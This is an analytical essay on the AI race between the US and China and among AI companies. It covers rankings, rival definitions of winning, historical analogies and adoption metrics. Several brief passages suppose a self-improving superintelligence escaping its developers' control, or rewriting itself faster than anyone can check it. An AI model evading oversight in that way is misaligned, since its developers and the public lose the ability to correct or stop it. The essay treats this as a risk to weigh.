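# Winners of the AI Race: What Winning Would Mean and Whether Anyone Will

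## What the AI race is and who is in it

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence and to gain the most from it. The competitors include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and countries, above all the United States and China. People who talk about the race usually assume that somebody will win and that winning will matter a great deal. They rarely say what would count as winning, and those who do disagree about it.

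### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model gets good at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Developers train and run models on specialized chips in data centers, and the computing capacity those chips provide is called compute. Heather West, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that data centers need power, water, network connections and a lot of open land. She therefore treats Canada and the Gulf states as possible contenders, although neither has a leading model.

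The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the company keeps the parameters on servers it controls and customers pay to send requests. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once those parameters are released, the developer can no longer cut users off or charge them for each request, which matters for almost every question about who wins.

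Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it already has. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since moved much earlier, and Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence.

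The step from AGI to superintelligence could be quick if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Better systems would then build still better ones, making progress much faster. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happened, a contestant with a lead of a few months could pull further ahead. Most of the argument that coming first could be decisive depends on this possibility.

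### Companies against companies, countries against countries

The term "AI race" combines two contests. In one, companies compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors' money. The main American companies are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their Chinese rivals include Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). In the other, the United States and China compete over military strength, economic growth and whose technology the rest of the world comes to depend on.

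A country and its companies can win or lose separately. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the position of the United States hardly changes. If American companies cut prices until none of them makes a profit, the United States could still have the best AI in the world. A Chinese laboratory that gives away its models' parameters may do a lot for China's standing but earn very little from it.

The interests of countries and their companies sometimes conflict. West told GZERO Media that some buyers prefer Chinese open-weight models because they worry that Washington will again restrict exports of powerful American ones. A country's companies can therefore lose customers because of a policy that protects the national lead. Companies can also gain at the expense of governments, including their own. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was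 moving from government to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

The countries may not be running the same race. According to West, the United States wants the most capable models, China wants the most people around the world to use its models, and Europe wants to write the rules, and each is winning at what it wants. This is suspiciously neat, since each comes first on the measure that suits it, but other evidence also suggests that their aims differ. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American racing could change that. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.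 Xi's remark is weak evidence by itself, because the leader of the country in second place has an obvious reason to object to dominance by the country in first.

### Where the race talk came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the claim that whoever gets to superintelligence first, whether a state or some other group, could take over the world. For some years, mostly academics discussed the idea. It reached American policy in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, so the comparison implied a government program with a single goal and an enemy who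 might get there first.

In July 2025 the White House published a national AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. At an event to promote it, President Donald Trump said that America had started the race and was going to win it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that nobody had named a clear prize or finish line, and that objection still stands. Anyone could check goals like "build the bomb before Hitler does" and "put a man on the moon", but not "build AI that is smarter than people", because companies don't agree on what "smart" means. Axios added that winning the older races had achieved less than people hoped. The nuclear race led to a decades-long stalemate, and after the moon landings both superpowers gave up sending people beyond Earth's orbit.

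Axios went further and called the race a convenient fiction, arguing that the "beat China" message came largely from the industry and that AI innovations spread too fast for a lead to matter much. The source of the message is a good reason for suspicion, but companies with something to gain can still be right. The argument about spread is stronger, but an intelligence explosion would put it in doubt, because a follower who copies last month's methods gains little if the leader's systems have since become far more capable.

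Trump returned to the theme at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins", according to the transcript in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He also claimed that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and promised not to stifle AI's growth, according to the Reuters account in Al-Monitor's *Trump at UN* (2026).

In the same speech, Trump announced that the US government would from then on use "super intelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general. That usage includes ordinary chatbots, so the sentence should not be read as a prediction about systems that far exceed the best humans. Trump had posted the same line on social media a day earlier with "AI" in place of "super intelligence". He did not say in either version what the winner would gain.

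The companies have been no more precise. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found in October 2026 that none of the four had published a definition of winning, or even a target for its 2027 market share. Weeks earlier, their leaders had publicly agreed that the race should slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for common safety standards, international coordination on the rate of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay.

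Then, in the second week of October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new products. These releases are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem, because Amodei had asked companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities, and Anthropic's product, Claude Haiku 5.5, was a cheap model well below the frontier. The harder test is whether any of the three would hold back a stronger model while a rival or a Chinese laboratory went ahead.

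### Who is ahead in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the best-known independent ranking of capability, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta is close behind on some measures. The best Chinese models, from Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, trail by some months.

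That ranking is the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of it, so developers cannot easily train a model on the test material. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

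Fable 5.2's lead is small and recent. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that Fable 5.2 is ahead only at its maximum setting, where it uses the most computation on each answer. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62. On October 27, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was first with 58 points, and Google's best model had 50. By November 17, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place and lost it to Fable 5.2.

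Other measures put different companies ahead. The Arena platform shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In the last full week of November, Google's models held the top three places, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was eighth and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Anthropic took the top three places on Arena's separate list for building websites. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index, which OpenAI led before the newest releases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software engineering.

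| Ranking | What it measures | First | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, November 17 | Difficult tests in four areas | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Arena overall, November 23–29, from ITHome | Users' votes between anonymous answers | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 1527 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 1520 |
| Arena web development, same week, from ITHome | Users' votes on websites | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 1822 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 1820 |
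| Epoch AI's index, before the newest releases, from Lee | Combined scores from many tests | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 166 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 164 |

So three companies can each claim first place, depending on the measure, and their lead over the Chinese models also depends on the measure. The best Chinese model on Arena's overall list, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranks 22nd but is only 39 points behind the leader. On the standard chess scale, a gap of that size means the leader would win about 56 of every 100 votes. The gap is much clearer on the harder tests in the Intelligence Index, where Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, against 58 for the leader. People with everyday questions may hardly notice this difference, although it matters a lot to a research laboratory.

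All of these rankings cover models that outsiders can try. They leave out models that companies keep for themselves or offer only to approved customers, as OpenAI does with its security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

### What a winner might win

Topping a ranking puts a contestant ahead in the race, but this is valuable only if it leads to something else. One possible prize is adoption, meaning how widely people, companies or countries use a contestant's AI. China's open-weight strategy aims for adoption, as does the White House's target for market share. West would choose adoption over the other prizes, because he sees little point in building AI that no one uses.

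A company can have a billion users and lose money on them, so profit is a different prize. Profit depends on how much of the value that AI creates stays with the firm that built it rather than going to customers, suppliers and imitators.

Impact is the difference a contestant's work makes to the world, whether or not the contestant intends or benefits from it. Influence is the ability to shape what others choose or are able to do. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had something like influence in mind when he told an Axios event in 2025 that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world".

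The most extreme form of winning is outright dominance, in which one company, country or group gets so far ahead that nobody else can resist it. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. This is the only sense of winning that by definition allows only one winner.

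## What it takes for a race to have a winner

Every prize in the AI race except dominance could have several winners or none. Checking a claim that somebody has won requires knowing the contestant, the measure, the date that counts, and how long the lead must last.

The claim that the United States won the car race is true if the contestants are countries, the measure is the number of cars they make, the date is 1950, and a lead of a few decades is enough. If the measure is who built the first practical car, Germany won, thanks to Karl Benz. If the date is today, the winner is China. If the contestants are today's companies, the winner is Toyota, which is Japanese. If the lead has to last a century, nobody has won.

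Claims about AI usually leave out at least one of these items, most often the last. For example, Google led the Intelligence Index for less than three weeks in autumn 2026, which was a win only if a lead that short counts.

The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the same problem by asking what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China, as some people want. It could hack Chinese AI programs, threaten air strikes, sell China access, or enjoy fast economic growth until China catches up. The essay doubts that any government would carry out the aggressive plans, and the peaceful ones let the lead run out. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that a country seeking a lasting military win would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.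 They consider one peaceful way to stay ahead, an intelligence explosion, but doubt that it would work.

### Scott Alexander's argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case against race talk in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. It has four premises:

1. Most important technologies made some pioneers rich without giving anyone lasting dominance. Thomas Edison made a fortune from electricity, and Benz and Henry Ford did the same with cars, but every developed country now has both. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates got rich from computers, yet the center of chip manufacturing is in Taiwan.
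2. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly easier to detect. When it built nuclear weapons, they had only ordinary bombs, since no slightly worse version destroys half a city.
3. AI has so far resembled the stealth bomber. A developer who is two years behind has worse AI, but still has AI.
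4. AI would resemble the bomb only if there were some threshold beyond which it improved itself extremely fast. A country could then go to bed six months behind and wake up hopelessly behind.

Alexander was mainly attacking people who make two conflicting claims, that AI is too ordinary a technology to be dangerous and that slowing down for safety would mean losing a race that decides everything. If AI is ordinary, coming second is no disaster and there is time for safety work. But if there is a threshold, safety work is urgent, because a developer whose AI rewrote itself overnight would have no chance to check that it still did what people wanted.

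Alexander was skeptical of the threshold in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's later essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes there is a race and considers how the threshold would affect it. According to the essay, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and plans to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. That plan makes sense if AI improves gradually, but if American models became superintelligent before Chinese ones did, the robots and drones would matter much less.

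### How well the history holds up

The first premise is the weakest. Erusian, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, replied that these were all races and that somebody won them. The American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. By the second, the Americans had more trucks than horses, while the Germans had more horses. In the 1970s the Soviet Union gave up on its own computer designs and copied Western ones. Erusian also says that Britain won the electricity race, but that is harder to defend because American and German firms soon led the industry.

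Alexander replied by asking how to distinguish a country that merely came first from one that used its lead to make its rivals wish they had won. That is the right question, and the truck example doesn't answer it. Other readers pointed out that Germany had a smaller industrial base and too little oil. It might well have been short of trucks even if a German company had developed mass production before Ford.

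Britain is a harder case for Alexander, because it industrialized first and went on to dominate much of the world. Its share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Britain also defeated China decisively in the First Opium War of 1839–1842. The forum post *Why did Europe conquer the world?* gives a political reason for that victory and a technical one, the Industrial Revolution. Britain's rise didn't require a threshold, since steam engines and cotton mills improved gradually over decades, and a country that was well ahead in them still gained enormous power over others.

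Britain's industrial lead was temporary. By 1900 the United States had 23.6% of world manufacturing and Britain had 18.5%. By 1913 Germany had also passed Britain, with 17.7% of world industrial production to Britain's 14.0%, according to Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*. Whether Britain won therefore depends on whether a win has to be permanent or only has to last a few decades. Either way, the lead had serious consequences for China, which Britain defeated in 1842 while it was still ahead.

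It is also unclear how much of Britain's power came from technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who wrote a book on technology and the rise of great powers, told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that the book covers how technology drove Britain's rise, if it was the driving force, and does not offer a general explanation of why Britain became a great power.

Alexander's stealth bomber also fits the argument less well than it seems to. Arbel and Tokson mostly agree with Alexander about AI, but they list stealth aircraft among the technologies in which leads have lasted for decades. Another is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical know-how that nobody can learn from a published paper. A lead can therefore last without any threshold if the product is hard enough to make. Arbel and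 Tokson think AI is much easier to copy, since its methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

The premise about nuclear weapons holds up better, but even the bomb was less of an all-or-nothing technology than Alexander suggests. Several readers noted that the United States had very few bombs in 1945 and needed years to build an arsenal. Its firebombing of Tokyo that March had already killed people on a scale comparable to Hiroshima. The United States was indisputably the first to get the bomb, and on a definite date, but its lead did not last. Its monopoly ended after four years, as Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

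How much those four years mattered depends on what else was happening at the time. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the race for the bomb mattered during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference in the Cold War. A short lead in reaching an AI threshold could likewise decide a war already under way but change much less in peacetime.

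### Whether there is a finish line

In a September interview, the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says there is none. He wonders whether AI companies are like carmakers raising their top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers would care, but other people would hardly notice. The AI race may become a contest for a shrinking group of users who need the very best model, while everyone else gets by with a much weaker one.

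Furman expects that, for the economy as a whole, how people use AI will matter much more than which country reached the frontier first. He makes two exceptions. In cybersecurity, espionage and war, the second-best system may not work against the best one. The location of the leading companies also affects who gets rich from owning their shares.

The comparison with cars works only if people keep wanting the same things from AI. A better model may do jobs that the older one could not do at all, which would make it more like the first airplane than a faster car. The small group that needs the best model probably includes the AI companies themselves. If they use their best models to build the next ones, having the best model could matter a great deal even if nobody else paid for it.

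The military exception may be narrower than Furman suggests. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned its recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was 20 months old, because approving a newer one for secret work can take more than a year. The old model was evidently good enough. Johannes Späth (2026) writes in *The Great AI Game* that a Pentagon system running on Claude helped planners select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours. A country's advantage in war depends on how the systems it has in use compare with its enemy's, and those systems may not include its best model.

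The opposite view is that superintelligence is the race's finish line. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy circles took up the idea after ChatGPT's release that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would seize lasting dominance. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by Roggeveen, describes two ways this might happen. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattacks, or an intelligence explosion might give the laboratory or state that controlled it a scientific lead that nobody could close.

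This view supplies all four items. The contestant is whoever controls the system, the measure is superintelligence, the date is the day the system crosses the threshold, and the result lasts forever. No lesser milestone seems to be enough. Chen and colleagues think AI already has human-level intelligence, and no country dominates the world because of it.

Wang accepts that AI is very important but doubts that the first superintelligence would settle the race. China is behind, but not by years, so its laboratories would probably follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* makes the same point about companies. The first with a fully self-improving model might lead for a month or two, and then others could overtake it. But people who think the race has a finish line would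 say that a month or two is enough, so the disagreement is largely about how fast AI could improve itself.

If the developers lost control of their superintelligence, no company or country would have won. Alexander thinks they would probably lose control in any takeoff fast enough to produce a finish line.

### Published lists of ways to win

Several writers list multiple finish lines instead of one. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five races between the United States and China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their July 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article.

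| Race | Aim | Position in 2025, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Reach AGI first | Narrow American lead, with China's top models months behind |
| National security | Turn AI into military and intelligence advantage | China better placed to put commercial technology to military use |
| Economic integration | Use AI throughout the economy | United States ahead in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
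| Global technology | Supply the chips, data centers and standards that other countries use | United States focused on wealthy partners, China moving into poorer countries |
| Race to the bottom | Avoid accidents, misuse and loss of control | Both countries under pressure to cut corners on safety |

The list usefully separates building AI from using it, since a country can be good at one and bad at the other. The last entry differs from the rest because it is a race that both countries should want to avoid. If it ended in a global disaster, having been the more careful country would not help much.

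Kahl and Mitre do not explain how to combine five results into one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Brian Jackson, 2026) suggests that the winner is whoever accumulates the most benefit over time, after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that got advanced AI second could then overtake the first by handling it better. This rule addresses how long the result must last, which most lists leave out. It would be very hard to apply, because it requires measuring military power, economic growth and avoided accidents on the same scale. It also assumes a future in which AI does a lot of damage but never causes a catastrophe.

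*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes three ways for a great power to win, each requiring a different export policy. To win militarily, a country should keep its best models and chips from almost everyone. To win economically, it should sell them as widely as possible. To build a sphere of influence, it should sell to countries that accept its conditions and shut its rival out of their markets. A government that tries to do all three will undermine its own efforts, and AI Frontiers found that neither Washington nor Beijing had yet decided which to pursue.

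Graylin sorts the contests by structure. A simple race to a benchmark has one winner, but the lead changes every month and is worth little. An arms race depends on secrecy and on denying technology to the other side. An innovation race has many rounds and many winners. A platform race never ends, and success depends on how many people build on a contestant's technology. Graylin thinks America is investing in the first two, while China increasingly competes in the other two, where the long-term value is.

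This adds the question of how many contestants can win at once, which the other lists skip. But Graylin is too quick to count platforms among the contests with room for several winners. Furman cites Google in search and Meta in social networking as examples of markets where one company took most of the prize. Furman doubts that AI will go the same way, but showing that it won't requires evidence about AI, which calling it a platform race does not provide.

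### Coming first and being better off

A contestant can do well in rank, by placing ahead of its rivals, or in absolute gain, by ending up better off than it would have been without the technology. One contestant can rise in rank only if another falls, but all of them can make absolute gains at once. Britain lost first place in manufacturing at the end of the nineteenth century, but its industrial output grew by about 40% between 1885–94 and 1905–13, according to Fordham University's figures.

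People who reject the idea of a single winner may mean different things. "Several winners" means different contestants come first on different measures, or they share a prize that doesn't have to go to just one of them. "No winner" means nobody meets the chosen standard, for example because no lead lasts long enough. "Everyone gains" means all contestants end up better off than they would have been without AI, whatever order they finish in.

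These are easy to confuse. Max Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* argues that nobody can win because there is no finish line, and recommends sharing the benefits as people did with the satellite navigation system GPS. But GPS had a clear winner, the American military, which built it and still runs it, and the whole world gains from using it. It is also possible for nobody to win and nobody to gain. Two countries could spend heavily on AI weapons, stay level with each other, and both end up less safe.

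Whether it matters who has the best AI depends on what it is used for. A better mousetrap in Germany does not make anyone else's useless, as one of Alexander's readers put it, but a better missile defense might make a neighbor's missiles useless. Späth argues that only first place counts for the United States and China, because they are competing for global dominance, while other countries need only AI that is good enough and can get it without building a frontier model. His claim about other countries is more convincing than his claim about the two powers. His own evidence is that open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months, which would make first place short-lived for the United States and China too.

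Alexander makes an extreme case for absolute gain. If AI brought thousands of years of progress in a few years, there would be so much wealth that it would hardly matter who came first, provided the person in charge was not a sadist. Some readers doubted that the current candidates would meet even that condition. Others worried about a ruler who sincerely believed that misery was good for people. A winner that rich could easily afford to share, but nobody could force them to.

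## Winning by adoption

A contestant can win by adoption in two ways. It has a seller's win when others use what it builds, and a user's win when its own people and firms use AI well, no matter who built it.

Suppose a German carmaker redesigns its factories around a Chinese open-weight model, and its cars become cheaper to make. China wins as the seller and Germany wins as the user, while the United States wins as neither, even if it has the best model.

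### Selling AI to the world

The White House has mostly talked about selling AI. In July 2025 David Sacks, its AI and crypto czar, said the United States will have won if American companies have about 80% of the AI market in five years, and that something will have gone badly wrong if Huawei has 80% (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, 2025).

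This test is more precise than most talk of winning, because it specifies the contestants, a number and a date. But Sacks did not say what the 80% is a share of. Huawei's main role in AI is making chips, which suggests computing hardware, yet "market share" could just as well mean chatbots or business software. The test also produces no winner if, for example, American companies have 55% of the market in 2030 and Chinese companies have 35%. Sacks seems to have thought such a split unlikely, since he expected one of the two countries to dominate.

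Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, agreed that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. For Krishnan, the race covers the whole AI "stack", meaning the chips, the models that run on them, and the applications people use. The aim is for most of the world to use the American stack.

A country can gain market share in one layer of the stack and lose it in another as a result. When Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese laboratory, the American share of the chip market rises, but the laboratory may use those chips to build a model that takes customers from American ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued at the same Axios event that such sales are self-defeating for this reason, even when the chips are old. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technology. Both effects could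 be real, and policymakers can't use a market-share target to decide which matters more unless it specifies how much each layer counts. Anthropic competes with Chinese models and does not sell chips, so it has a commercial interest in Amodei's position.

### Using AI well at home

Much of the argument that use matters comes from Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These technologies keep improving for decades, are useful in almost every industry, and bring their full benefits only after people redesign other things around them.

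According to an older theory, countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while their lead lasts. Ding argues that countries gain more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies. This takes decades and depends less on brilliant inventors than on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can make the technology work in a brewery or a shipyard.

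Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's rivals had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. In the second, Germany dominated the advanced chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools in many kinds of manufacturing. In the third, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people in the 1980s expected its economy to overtake America's, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because Americans used computers in more parts of the economy, helped by universities that trained large numbers of software engineers.

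Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly told the US Senate in May 2025 that the countries that gain most from such a technology are often those that adopt it fastest and most broadly, rather than those that invented it (Smith, 2025, *Winning the AI Race*). He added that even an obviously better product can spread slowly. Nearly 150 years after Edison's light bulb, more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home. Smith therefore asked for AI teaching in schools and community colleges. Microsoft would benefit from having more trained AI users, but that doesn't make his account of history wrong.

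China has official targets for this kind of win. The AI Plus plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, calls for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. China could meet these targets without having the best model. But it is unclear what the targets require, because 70% could refer to people, companies or devices, and a phone with an AI assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant.

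The main historical objection to Ding is that something other than the spread of technology may explain these countries' rise. The United States had a huge domestic market and plenty of cheap coal, iron and oil. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports depended heavily on natural resources in the decades when the country was pulling ahead. Perhaps a country that big and rich in minerals would have overtaken Britain anyway.

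A defender of Ding can reply that the United States also overtook Britain in output per worker, which size alone does not explain. This is only a partial answer, because cheap resources could explain some of that lead. The Japanese case supports Ding better, because America's mineral wealth hardly changed between Japan's years of catching up and its years of falling back. But Japan also had a property crash and an aging population, and three cases are a small sample.

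I would add one doubt about applying the theory to AI at all.

The technologies Ding studied took decades and many engineers to spread, but an AI system can teach new users how to use it and write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. If that shortens adoption to a few years, a large supply of engineers may matter less than it did for machine tools.

### What the units count

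OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. It had 900 million in late February. OpenAI had hoped to pass 1 billion sooner but met stronger competition, according to CTV News.

Google reports monthly users for its Gemini app. The app had 950 million in the second quarter, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that it had passed 1 billion. A monthly count includes people who use an app only once that month, so it is never lower than a weekly count for the same app. ChatGPT's lead is therefore larger than a comparison of its weekly count with Gemini's monthly count suggests. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next-largest AI app.

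User counts don't measure how much each person uses a product or whether they pay for it. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users.

One way to measure adoption is to count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. This count gives far more weight to a programmer, who uses many tokens, than to someone who asks for a recipe. Krishnan suggested this measure for the national race, though Axios noted that it would be hard to apply, especially to Chinese systems.

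OpenAI and Google publish token counts for their APIs, which let other firms' software send requests to their models. OpenAI's figure from earlier in 2026 was more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Google's was 22 billion in the second quarter, up from 16 billion the quarter before, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). The two were probably close to level early in the year, and Google has since published a higher figure.

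Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, but the investor Vinod Khosla thinks tokens are a better guide to the AI race. He argues that quarterly sales are a short-term measure, while tokens are the intelligence both companies provide, Asianet Newsable reports. OpenAI charges less per token, and Khosla says it is gaining share as a result. He expects OpenAI's spending on research and computing to give it lower costs in the long run.

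The logic is sound within limits. If a company halves its price and sells 50% more tokens, its revenue falls by a quarter even though customers are using its models more. But Khosla's firm was OpenAI's first venture capital investor, with $50 million, and the measure he prefers favors OpenAI over Anthropic, though perhaps not over Google.

Token counts also measure effort better than results. A model that uses 10,000 tokens to fix a bug scores ten times as high as one that uses 1,000, though most customers would prefer the second. Different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so their counts are not quite comparable. API figures leave out the companies' own chatbots, and nobody has a full count for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

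For those models, the usual substitute is downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found that Chinese companies had recently overtaken American ones, with about 17% of downloads against 16% in the year to August 2025. Independent developers and community groups accounted for much of the rest. American companies are still in this market. Google says that people have downloaded its small open models, called Gemma, more than 900 million times.

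Download counts are weak evidence of how many people use a model. Automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, and a student may download one and never run it. But a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. Download counts therefore can't show whether more people use Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

**Compute sold.** Sales of chips and computing capacity are easier to track because the products are expensive and physical. They show who supplies the hardware, but not whose models run on it or whether the work is useful, and some of the chips may be idle. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Brazil counts as American adoption if the measure is compute sold, and as Chinese adoption if the measure is tokens.

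**Firms using AI.** The share of firms that use AI is the closest measure of what Ding cares about. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in at least one part of the business. China and Europe had the largest increases over the previous year.

The survey counts an organization as a user even if only one department has adopted AI, so a high share of users doesn't mean that adoption is nearly complete. A firm that gives its marketing team a chatbot counts, though it has changed far less than the carmaker that rebuilds its factories. The survey also found that use of agents at scale was below 10 percent in nearly every business function. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds of respondents reported not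 using them.

### Which countries use AI most

Stanford HAI's report ranks the United States 24th in the world for generative AI use, with 28.3% of working-age people using it in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64.0%, followed by Singapore with 60.9%. (The report's summary gives the Emirates 54%, apparently by mistake, since its chart has 64%.) Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher writing in GeekWire, found the American result shocking. The United States had 23 times as much private AI investment as China, yet its usage rate was about 13 percentage points below the rate expected for its income.

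Etzioni suspects that Americans hold back from using AI because they expect it to make their jobs worse and distrust the government that would regulate it. He may be right, but the ranking is less reliable than it looks. It uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymous data from its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population.

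This method has several weaknesses:

- One visit to any of 19 AI tools counts the same as daily use, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe*.
- It leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) points out.
- It captures only part of the use on Apple devices and lacks good data for China, Russia and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

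The gap on Apple devices could matter a lot for the United States, where they are especially popular. Another reason for doubt is that the same chapter of Stanford HAI's report has two estimates for roughly the same population, one almost double the other. The higher estimate, the report's headline claim that generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, comes from surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64. At 53%, the United States would rank third, although surveys would probably give higher figures for other countries too.

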